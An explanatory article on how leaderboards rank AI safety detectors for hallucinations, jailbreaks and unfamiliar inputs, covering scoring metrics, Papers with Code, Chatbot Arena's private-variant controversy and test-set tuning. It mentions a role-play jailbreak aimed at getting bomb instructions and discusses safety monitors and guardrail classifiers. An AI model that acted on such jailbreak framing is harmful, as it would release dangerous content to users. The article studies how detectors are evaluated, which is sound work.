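# How leaderboards shape which AI safety detection methods get adopted

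## Safety detectors and the tables that rank them

A safety detector is a program that scores an AI system's inputs or outputs for how likely they are to be false, harmful or unfamiliar. Developers want detectors because language models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, some users try to talk the models out of their safety rules, and every trained system eventually meets an input unlike its training data. A monitor is a detector that runs in a deployed system and triggers an action, such as blocking a reply or alerting a human reviewer, when the score crosses a threshold.

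There are far more detectors than anyone can try, with hundreds of papers on unfamiliar inputs alone. So people turn to leaderboards, public tables that rank methods or models by their score on a fixed test. A researcher may use the top rows to pick a baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat, and a company may use them to pick a product. The top row's usefulness to either of them depends on who ran the test and how the separate scores were combined into one.

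### Three detection tasks

Hallucination detection looks for false statements by a language model. A model asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened may answer 1923, the year construction began, as confidently as it would give the right answer, 1932. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns 0 if the answer agrees in meaning with a truthful one, and 1 otherwise. In practice, the 16 detectors it compares return a number that is higher when the risk is greater. They base that number on very different evidence. One asks the model how confident it is. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they disagree. SAPLMA trains a small classifier on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, so it needs access that customers of closed commercial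 models do not have. A detector can do well on one backbone model (the model being examined) and badly on another.

Jailbreak detection looks for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. For example, a user who wants instructions for making a bomb might ask the model to play a chemist in a novel who never refuses a question. The usual tool is a guardrail model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one with a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. Its policy lists jailbreaks as one of nine categories of unwanted content and applies that category only to inputs. Responses are classified by the harm in their content, even when a jailbreak produced them. A score for detecting unsafe prompts in general therefore doesn't measure how well a model detects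 jailbreaks, although readers can easily assume it does.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs of a kind the model was not trained on. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a car shown to a classifier of animals. The classifier has no label for "none of these", so it will name some animal. In the paper's notation, a function S(x) scores how unfamiliar the input x looks, and the detector flags x if S(x) is at or above a threshold λ. Most detectors for the other two tasks fit the same form. A guardrail model that returns only a label has, in effect, a built-in threshold.

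### What the scores measure

The most common score for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a detector gives two false answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83 (many papers multiply by 100 and print 83). Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, prefer AUROC because it depends neither on a threshold nor on the balance of positives and negatives in the test. AUROC also identifies detectors that can't tell false answers from correct ones. *HalluScan* (2026) includes two of these as baselines, one that assigns random scores and one that gives every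 answer the majority label. Both have an AUROC of about 0.50, even though the second would be 90% accurate on a test where nine in ten answers are correct.

OOD researchers often also report the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, or FPR@95, where lower is better. With 1,000 unfamiliar and 1,000 familiar images, they lower the threshold until the detector catches 950 of the unfamiliar ones, then count how many familiar ones it also flags. If it flags 300, the FPR@95 is 30%. Unlike AUROC, FPR@95 describes a single operating point, meaning one threshold and the error rates it produces. It also depends on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar images as positive, and a paper that counts familiar ones instead will report a different number under the same name.

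Tables of guardrail models mostly use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a test holds 100 unsafe prompts and a guardrail model flags 120 prompts, 90 of them unsafe, its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.90 and its F1 0.82. F1 needs only labels, so it can be computed even for commercial services that return nothing else, as some do. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that average precision, which covers all thresholds, can't be computed for a service that gives no probability scores.

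F1 is convenient, but two guardrail models with nearly the same F1 can differ considerably in how often they flag harmless content. The formula leaves out the safe prompts that a model correctly lets through. A program that flags everything is useless, but on a test that is half unsafe it has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrail models, nevertheless calls F1 "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness", though it also defines separate rates for false alarms and misses. *Exstill* (2026), a developer's test of its own guardrail models against public ones, shows why those separate rates are useful. One of its models came within a point of a Qwen3Guard model at recognising harm, and flagged harmless content less than half as often.

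The attack success rate of a jailbreak is the number of harmful goals the attacker achieved divided by the number attempted, so 40 successes on 100 forbidden requests give a rate of 0.40. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the denominator counts goals, not tries. If each try has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 independent tries works is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. One published jailbreak method drew 392 responses per request in a comparison with a rival that got a single response. A detector can serve in this kind of measurement as a defence, which ought to lower the rate, or as the judge that decides which attacks succeeded.

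### Who runs the test, and what gets a rank

The easiest way to fill a leaderboard is to copy existing scores. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,045 leaderboards for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, and found that 61.63% take in scores that someone else produced. Operators or volunteers collect these scores from papers and model descriptions, or developers test their own models and submit the results. A site that copies scores from papers without rerunning the methods is called a result aggregator. It can cover many methods with little work, but each row is only as reliable as its source, and some sites let any registered user add, change or delete rows. Even accurate rows may not be comparable. Li and colleagues found that papers on hallucination detectors use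 different backbone models, prompts and ways of sampling answers, so a two-point gap between rows may come from those differences rather than from the detectors.

A rerun benchmark removes that problem, because its maintainers run all the methods themselves in one codebase. In OpenHalDet the backbone model answers each question once for the record and five more times at random; the software saves the answers together with their probabilities and hidden states, and every detector then works from the same saved material. Zhang and colleagues did the equivalent for nearly 40 image methods and their combinations, and set aside separate images for tuning, since earlier researchers had sometimes tuned their detectors on the test images. Central testing is common for language models as well: 41.15% of the leaderboards in Zhao and colleagues' survey do it, some of them alongside other methods. (The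 survey counted tables of models, so its proportions need not hold for tables of detectors.)

A benchmark that reruns existing methods often tests reimplementations, new versions written for the comparison. MIND, a hallucination detector, originally learned from labels that its own procedure generated. Li and colleagues judged that procedure too closely tied to its original setting and trained their version on the benchmark's labelled answers instead. The row marked "MIND" therefore shows how well one reasonable adaptation of MIND works.

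Some tables are named after a detection problem but rank language models, not detectors. Many "hallucination leaderboards" are of this kind. The operator runs one detector over the answers of many language models and orders the models by how often it flags their answers. Because every row uses the same detector, the table can't show which detector is good.

The judge's mistakes do get into the ranking, however. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for attack success rates, and it holds for any rate that an imperfect judge counts:

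observed rate = (judge's true-positive rate × true rate) + (judge's false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured failure rate is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good responses, against 90% and 30% for the second. A reader of the table would call the first system safer, even though the two differ only in how the judge errs on them.

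### How the average picks the winner

Most leaderboards test on several datasets and sort by a single number. Suppose detectors A and B have these AUROC scores:

| Detector | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Median | Datasets won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95 | 70 | 70 | 78.3 | 70 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 76 | 77.0 | 76 | 2 |

Detector A leads by the mean, while detector B leads by the median and by the number of datasets won. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) compares all three rules, along with the mean rank, as ways to order methods. None of these rules is a mistake, but whoever builds the table picks one, and that choice sometimes determines which method ranks first.

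A single dataset can decide which detector ranks first. Li and colleagues report that, with Qwen3-8B as the backbone model, SAPLMA has a mean AUROC of 75.68 over 17 datasets and MIND has 74.20. But MIND scores higher on nine of the 17. SAPLMA leads because of HotpotQA, where it scores 95.31 and MIND scores 57.81. Without HotpotQA, MIND leads by 75.2 to 74.5. MIND also leads, by 74.7 to 73.1, if one averages over the benchmark's eight application scenarios instead of its datasets, because the eight question-answering datasets then count as one scenario. The ranking also appears to depend on only a handful of HotpotQA answers. Every HotpotQA score for this backbone is a multiple of 1/64 or halfway between two such multiples, as one would expect if the test contained only 64 pairs of a false and a correct answer, which eight of each would produce.

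Guardrail rankings can also depend on how a model with more than one mode is scored. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The 8-billion-parameter version's average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode's score on each of seven benchmarks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* discloses this in a note under the table. Either mode on its own averages about 86, below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. Someone who deploys the model has to choose a mode without knowing which benchmark future prompts will resemble, so 86 seems the fairer figure. *Exstill* also uses the better-mode convention, for every model in its comparison. In a table in *GLiGuard* (2026), PolyGuard-Qwen-7B has the best average on prompts and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has the best on responses.

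Ranking by mean win rate (the share of rivals that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks) can make a benchmark harder to rig than ranking by the mean. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, asked how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to push a given language model to first place. On a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks under the mean and 22 under mean win rate. That advantage matters where developers have a motive to cheat. But rules that use only the order of the models discard the size of the gaps between them. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) criticizes the average rank for treating the distance from first to fifth place like the distance from 21st to 25th, where the difference is usually negligible. Somebody choosing a detector would probably do better to ignore the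 average and find the dataset most like their own traffic. If that is Dataset 1 in the table above, A is the right choice under any rule.

### Adoption and usefulness

Gordienko and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, and François and colleagues urge developers to consult safety benchmarks and leaderboards when they select a model. Both remarks concern language models, and neither shows that a high rank leads people to adopt a detector. Developers may not follow the recommendation, and rank would correlate with adoption even if buyers never saw a leaderboard, as long as good systems tended both to rank high and to attract buyers.

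A highly ranked detector may not make a useful monitor. A monitor has to work at one threshold, on traffic where real positives may be rare, and AUROC accounts for neither. In the worst case, high ranks lead people to adopt detectors that do not work as monitors.

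## Papers with Code: collecting published scores in public tables

Papers with Code was a free website that, from 2018 to 2025, copied scores from machine-learning papers into public leaderboards and linked the papers to their code. In 2024 it held 566 of the 1,045 foundation-model leaderboards that Zhao and colleagues surveyed, more than GitHub and Hugging Face (sites where developers share code and models) combined. All but two of the 566 included scores that others had produced, and careless copying could add errors to any already in the papers.

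### How a score got into a table

Each entry recorded a task, a dataset, a metric and its value. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the site's team, gives the example of the image classifier EfficientNet-B7, which scored 0.844 in top-1 accuracy for image classification on ImageNet. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which the model's first guess is right. Entries with the same task, dataset and metric formed one leaderboard. Each row also included the method's name, a link to the paper and often a link to code.

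The site let any registered user edit its tables with little review, so errors were easy to introduce and to fix. Zhao and colleagues corrected 45 of the tables during their survey.

Typing in results by hand is slow, so the site's team built a program, AxCell, to help. It reads the LaTeX source of a paper, the file from which the authors typeset it, because tables taken from PDFs often lose their structure. AxCell first sorts the tables into main results, comparisons of variants of the authors' own method, and everything else. It then labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, the authors' model, somebody else's model or other. For each number it gathers clues from the row, the column, the caption and the surrounding text, and estimates which of the site's existing leaderboards the number belongs to:

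P(leaderboard | clues) ∝ P(leaderboard) × P(clue 1 | leaderboard) × P(clue 2 | leaderboard) × …

The formula treats the clues as independent. "SST-2" in a caption is good evidence for one dataset of film reviews, while a word that fits many datasets counts for less. Finally, AxCell discards low-confidence matches and scores for other people's models, then keeps only the best remaining score for each leaderboard.

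On papers already annotated by hand, 37.4% of the complete entries AxCell produced were correct, and it found 23.2% of the entries it should have found. That is far too poor to fill tables unattended, and the team instead had a person select a number in a paper and choose from five leaderboards that AxCell suggested. This worked much better. In tests where the cells already had correct labels, and with a hand-made list of dataset and metric names, the right leaderboard was among the five for 85% of results in speech recognition and 97% in semantic segmentation (labelling each pixel of an image).

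### Growth, closure and revival

The site grew quickly. Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019) reported more than 500 leaderboards and 8,500 papers with code in February 2019. *LEGOBENCH*, by Singh, Alam and colleagues (2024), reported 11,470 leaderboards with 70,559 entries by June 2023. The largest, for top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, had 863 entries, but the average was six. Zhao and colleagues downloaded 7,539 tables in 2024. Their lower figure may only reflect a different way of counting, since Singh and colleagues count a separate leaderboard for every metric.

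Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor founded Papers with Code, which joined Facebook AI, now part of Meta, in December 2019 (Meta AI, *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*, 2020). Meta closed it on 24 July 2025. The next day, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, announced a partnership with Meta to replace it, according to Coursera's guide to alternatives. The old address now leads to Hugging Face's Trending Papers, which lists popular papers with links to code but doesn't include the old leaderboards.

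Most of the detail about the closure comes from Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). It describes "Bad Gateway" errors, garbled text and unanswered complaints, and says that Meta gave no warning, despite an earlier promise that the site would "remain a neutral, open and free resource". Codesota runs a rival registry and presents itself as the site's successor, so it has a reason to make the closure sound bad. Coursera's guide takes the closure date from Codesota, so it does not independently confirm it.

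The site's data survives in a GitHub copy, last updated on 8 September 2025, that includes the evaluation tables, and volunteers keep a mirror on Hugging Face. Any tables the site had for hallucination, jailbreak or OOD detection should be in those files, as they were when last saved.

In May 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team relaunched the site at a new address. AI agents now parse the papers and build the leaderboards, though at first their developer checked the results personally. Niels (2026) explains in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that when someone submits a paper, AI fills in the task, the code link and the results. A week after the launch the site had about 3,000 results, a small fraction of the old total. Niels began with models that Hugging Face's Transformers software library supports. Detectors may take longer to appear, since many are methods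 applied to a model rather than models themselves.

### Different tests under one name

*Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that Stojnic and two other speakers at an October 2019 workshop said differences in data, training and processing make models hard to compare even on the same benchmark. The four parts of an entry record none of those differences, so the rows of a table might not be comparable. Also in 2019, Stojnic's company tried a remedy, a service called sotabench. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, researchers submitted their code and sotabench ran it on standard test data after every change to check whether it reached the published score.

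Published scores for the same model on the same questions can differ widely. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The testers had used different evaluation software. Two scores can also share a metric name but be calculated differently. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the same predictions from Llama-2-7B give a perplexity of 5.47 if one averages the errors over tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 8.79 if one averages over words.

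Detector scores depend on even more settings that a table row can leave out. *OpenHalDet* reports an AUROC of 95.31 for SAPLMA on HotpotQA with one backbone model, Qwen3-8B. Written as "hallucination detection, HotpotQA, AUROC, 95.31", the score would appear to hold for SAPLMA in general. An OOD test needs at least two datasets, one of familiar and one of unfamiliar inputs, so whoever adds the row has to fit both into one dataset name.

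Adding fields to the form helps only if people fill them in. Every Eval Ever, a newer aggregator that had more than 200,000 results in May 2026, has fields for the software, the settings and who ran the test, but in 98% of its rows nobody has recorded which platform ran the model. Wizwand is a successor to Papers with Code, built at first on its data. Coursera reports that since February 2026 Wizwand has used a language model to judge whether two results belong in the same comparison. That might catch a difference that the authors describe, but is unlikely to catch one they left out.

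### What the tables leave out

A paper usually contains many more results than an aggregator copies. An earlier dataset had taken 295 best results from 43 papers. *METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) records all 3,568 results in the same papers: 1,919 for baselines, 809 for proposed methods and 840 for variations on those methods. It also records the training data separately from the test data, so readers can tell whether a method was tested on data similar to its training data.

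Even choosing which variant's score to copy takes judgement. In one of the 43 papers, Narayan and colleagues proposed four versions of a model without making clear whether one was the main method. A rule of always copying the highest score removes the need to choose, but it gives a team with many variants more chances to rank well in the table.

The missing baselines are arguably a greater loss. When several teams test the same older method, comparing their scores shows how much the result depends on who ran it, and scores for reimplemented baselines for hallucination detectors do differ. AxCell was designed to keep only results for the model that a paper introduced, so it dropped these baseline scores. Readers of the finished table saw one score per method and could not tell that other teams had got different ones.

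Whole papers are also missing because nobody added them. The average table has six rows, so first place may mean only that a method beat the five others that somebody had entered. Hugging Face's own tables have a related weakness. In February, Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced that benchmark datasets could host leaderboards of user-submitted scores. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* explains that badges show whether a score is verified or merely community-provided. But according to a guide by EvalEval, the group behind Every Eval Ever, a model's author can reject submitted scores or hide them on the model's own page. Developers have an obvious motive to reject or hide low scores.

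### Leaderboard "smells"

Many faults are clerical errors. Zhao and colleagues called recurring faults "smells", after the programmers' term for signs of trouble in software, and sorted them into eight types. In 2024 they confirmed 476 cases, 438 of which fitted one of the types. By the end of the study, operators had fixed 207, some with corrections from the researchers.

| Smell | Meaning | Example |
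| --- | --- | --- |
| Confusing | Vague or unexplained content | SeaEval listed hundreds of scores of −1, an impossible value |
| Deprecated | Obsolete content still on display | C-Eval's table on GitHub no longer matched the one on its website |
| Inaccessible | Content that users cannot reach | For over a week, only people on a campus network could open the Safety Prompts leaderboard |
| Misdisplayed | Wrong display or format | On the LLM Safety Leaderboard, some models vanished when a user applied a filter, and did not return |
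| Mismatched | A label that contradicts the facts | Papers with Code listed HumanEval, a test of writing code, under image classification |
| Missing | Expected content that is absent | Papers with Code had 80 tables with no results, including one for question answering on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits |
| Redundant | Needless duplicates | Papers with Code had two identical entries in a table for MemexQA |
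| Unresponsive | Features that do not work | 135 leaderboards on Hugging Face produced runtime errors |

Zhao and colleagues counted the faults they came across, so their catalogue doesn't give the share of rows that were wrong, and many of the tables have since changed or disappeared. A plausible score obtained under different settings is also harder to spot than an impossible score or an empty table, and more likely to mislead someone choosing a detector.

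### Old scores after a correction

A score can stay in a table long after someone has shown that it is wrong. The best evidence of this comes from work on AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) rather than detectors. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) rechecked two public leaderboards in autumn 2026 using their saved records, without running any agents.

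One of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), includes a test in which agents handle airline customers' requests. In HAL's published results, a general-purpose agent program scored 13 points lower than one written for the test, on the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database and across nine language models. But the grading code ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose program often stopped before that happened. The code graded 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the other program, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them by the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose program's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the two programs tied.

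Most of that gain comes from tasks that only require looking something up. The benchmark counts these as solved if the database is unchanged at the end, so a program can pass them without finding the answer. On tasks that require changing the database, the program's accuracy rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33.

HAL had also counted some model calls twice when adding up costs, so it listed one run at $149.98 that had cost $74.99. Liu reported these errors and a third on 3 September 2026. The maintainers reproduced all three on their own data and added warnings dated 5 October to the leaderboard. As of 3 November, they had not changed the published scores and costs.

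A leaderboard typically computes each row once, so fixing the code doesn't change existing rows. Someone has to grade the old runs again, which can change the order even when everything goes well. τ²-bench, the second leaderboard in the audit, rescored 17 submissions on its banking test after an announced fix. One model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth, and 4 of the 136 pairs of submissions swapped order. The maintainers published both the old and new scores so that readers could see what had changed.

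Detector tests are probably less prone to this sort of grading error. Most of them compare one score with one label, and Liu considers such fixed tests less exposed than tests of agents, where the agent's behaviour can determine whether grading happens. But copied scores are as likely to be out of date for detectors as for agents. Liu notes that a warning on a web page doesn't reach people who copied the number earlier, and an aggregator consists of copied numbers. If a team corrects its detector's score in a new version of the paper, someone still has to notice and edit the row, and nobody does this in the frozen files of Papers with Code.

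### The case for aggregators

Aggregators cover far more tests than anyone could afford to rerun. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the tests in Every Eval Ever would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting failed attempts or the more expensive tests of agents. A rerun benchmark can cover a few dozen methods on one problem, while Papers with Code covered 1,660 tasks in 2023, many of which will probably never have a rerun benchmark.

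The links in the site's tables were probably more useful than the rankings. In Zhao and colleagues' survey, all of the site's foundation-model tables linked to the models' papers, code or websites, compared with 52% of the tables on GitHub. Someone who doubted a score could open the paper, read the settings and often run the method. Even a table with a few wrong numbers can help a researcher find baselines, as long as they read the linked papers.

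The site's team encouraged code sharing in other ways. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made the team's checklist for complete code part of its official submission process. The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code had already risen from 50% to about 75% the year before, so the checklist can't be credited with that increase.

An aggregator can also preserve conflicting scores that a single paper leaves out. Every Eval Ever keeps both of LLaMA's MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, as valid records, each with its source and any known settings. Its maintainers never overwrite an accepted record, and they publish corrections and retractions separately. A reader can then look for the reason the scores differ before relying on either.

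## Chatbot Arena: how selection and repeated tries raise a rank

Two scores for the same system can also differ by luck alone. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score can turn that luck into a higher rank. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a leaderboard of chat models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores that predict how often one model will beat another:

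chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score)/400))

A lead of 17 points, for example, means winning about 52% of the time.

Much of what happened on Arena doesn't apply to detector tables, which use fixed sets of labelled items instead of votes. But picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result in both cases. The inflation is smaller when detector variants are tested on the same items, because their scores tend to be too high or too low together. It is also harder to detect, because a detector paper usually reports one result on one fixed test, while Arena can collect new votes after a model's release.

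### Private tests on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited about two million Arena comparisons and found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels and reveal a score only for the one they released. It counted 27 such variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs between January and March 2025. Including Arena's separate table for vision models brings Meta's total to 43. According to the paper's later conference version, Meta made one model public, and it ranked second.

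To see how much a score could vary by luck, the team entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The April 2025 audit also found unequal access to Arena's data. Google received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) shared 29.7%. This was partly because Arena showed some companies' models far more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for one from the startup Reka.

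Old Arena prompts help developers prepare for new ones because users repeat some of them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The team trained three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. Their win rates against Llama-3.1-8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively, on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with a language model judging the answers. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, did not improve, so the gain seems specific to Arena-style prompts. Guardrail models could benefit from familiar test prompts in a similar way.

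Most of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena. The paper discloses this.

### The operators' reply

LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that any company could test as many variants as the system had room for, that its rules had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also pointed out that ArenaHard has no human voters, so a gain there is not a gain on Arena, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped.

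The main dispute is over how much private testing raises a score. The simulation by Singh and colleagues is reported in one part of their paper as showing a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, and in another as about 50 points for 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width is arbitrary but determines the size of the gain. It also objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. If a company tests ten variants and releases one that is better, the leaderboard should rank it higher. The operators' own simulation, which used identical variants and started from real Arena data, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

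The operators have the stronger argument about the size of the effect. But overlapping confidence intervals don't rule out an advantage from selection. They mean that identical models can easily get different scores, so a developer can benefit from entering the same model twice and keeping the higher score.

Votes collected after a model's release are a better defence. Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets every company test multiple variants, but marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. If the private votes stay in the average, new votes reduce the effect of luck without removing it. An 11-point bonus from 3,000 private votes would shrink to about 5.5 points after 3,000 new ones.

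### The best of many tries

Suppose ten variants of a detector are equally good, and each one's score has a standard error of 0.5 points, meaning that luck typically moves it by about that much. The average of the ten scores should be close to the true value, but the highest is probably too high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or 0.77 points, above the true value.

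| Variants tried | Expected luck of the best, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.12 |

The first few tries add the most. The operators' figure of 11 points also looks reasonable. Using the table, 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. The identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B had wider intervals, which imply a standard error of about 11 points. Keeping the better of two such copies would add about 6 points on average.

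Variants tested on the same items gain less. If a test happens to contain many easy questions, all ten variants score too high together, and choosing among them adds nothing to that error. Only the luck that differs between variants can make one of them win. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, then

expected gain = multiplier from the table × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, the best of ten gains 0.38 points instead of 0.77. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make very similar predictions, which lets researchers reuse a test set for longer before its results become misleading. On Arena, each variant is judged on mostly different prompts by mostly different voters, so the chance errors in the variants' scores are less correlated.

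### Choosing a detector's settings

Researchers can test many variants of a detector. If it reads a language model's hidden states, they have to choose one of the model's layers, the dozens of successive stages that process the text. If it samples several answers, they have to choose a temperature, which controls how random the answers are. With 32 layers, three sets of features and four temperatures, there are 384 combinations. If all 384 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.5 points, the best score would be about 1.5 points too high by chance if the errors were independent, and about half a point too high at a more realistic correlation of 0.9.

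Many tests are also noisier than that. An AUROC near 0.80, measured on 500 false and 500 correct answers, has a standard error of about 1.4 points by the usual approximation.

Choosing a layer is legitimate because some layers really are better. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested their detector, DRIFT, on single layers of an 80-layer model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC rose from 0.611 at layer 16 to 0.718 at layer 64. But layers 56 and 68 scored 0.709 and 0.711, and on another dataset layer 68 narrowly beat layer 64. Differences that small could easily be luck. If an author picks the best layer by its test score, the reported score includes that luck as well as the real improvement.

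Some papers report a detector's score at the layer that turned out best. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) scores SAPLMA and another older detector at what it calls the "oracle layer". A company deploying a monitor has to choose one layer in advance, and the best layer can change with the dataset. For a related classifier on Llama-3.1-8B, it is 14 on one dataset, 12 on another and 13 on a third. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) gives its probes (small classifiers trained on hidden states) their best layer for every model and dataset, but gives a rival that measures attention only the best of three. The probes get more tries, but that can't explain the paper's main result, because they beat the detectors that sample several answers by at least 0.367 in AUROC, far more than luck could add.

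This problem is easy to avoid. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) picks the layer using other datasets and keeps it fixed on the target dataset. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers using only the training set. OpenOOD's separate tuning images serve the same purpose. Researchers still lack a standard rule for choosing the layer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a range of existing criteria, found them unreliable for this task and proposed a new one.

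When a language model supplies the labels, authors get more tries because they can choose which model acts as the judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed ratings from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that differences connected with the judge accounted for 73% of the uncertainty in the average rating. The largest part of that 73% comes from some judges being stricter than others, and adding test items would do little to reduce it.

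### How much harm test-set tuning does

Textbooks forbid choosing settings by their test scores. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (October 2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much doing so inflates those scores. They trained 36,000 models, using eight architectures on each of five datasets. In each run, they tried 30 random settings, then picked the one that scored best on separate validation data and the one that scored best on the test set. The inflation is the difference between the two settings' test scores.

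The inflation was usually small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it averaged between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points, depending on the architecture. It was zero in 48.3% of those runs, nearly always because both methods had picked the same setting. On MRPC, where a model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, it averaged between 0.99 and 1.58 points, about the size of the ordinary variation between runs.

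The rankings hardly changed either. When every architecture received the same kind of tuning, the order stayed the same on three of the five datasets. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places, but the top model stayed first.

That is reassuring only if everyone tunes the same way. On MRPC, DeBERTa-v3-small led RoBERTa-base by 86.23 to 85.96 when both were tuned on validation data. If RoBERTa alone had been tuned on the test set, it would have scored 87.13 and taken first place. One-sided tuning would also have changed the winner on MNIST-1D, a small artificial dataset, though not on CIFAR-10. The same imbalance can easily arise in a detection paper if researchers tune their own method on the test set and run the baselines with default settings.

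Fregonara and colleagues tested no safety detectors. They note that random search, unlike a person adjusting a method by hand, doesn't learn from earlier results. They also note that their experiment covers one search at a time, whereas score inflation on a popular benchmark can build up as many teams reuse it.

### More entries, closer scores

Companies can benefit from repeated tries even without secret tests. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a theoretical case in which companies want first place on a leaderboard and may openly enter several copies of the same model. It assumes that voters behave exactly as Arena's formula predicts, so any advantage comes from chance variation in a limited number of votes. Each copy gives the company another chance to come first. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance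 of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

Copies also change the competition every model faces, which can help or hurt the company that enters them. The team proved that with enough models and votes, this effect is too small to cancel the benefit, as long as the copied model has a real but uncertain chance of winning. In simulations based on Arena's scores from 1 January 2026, some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy.

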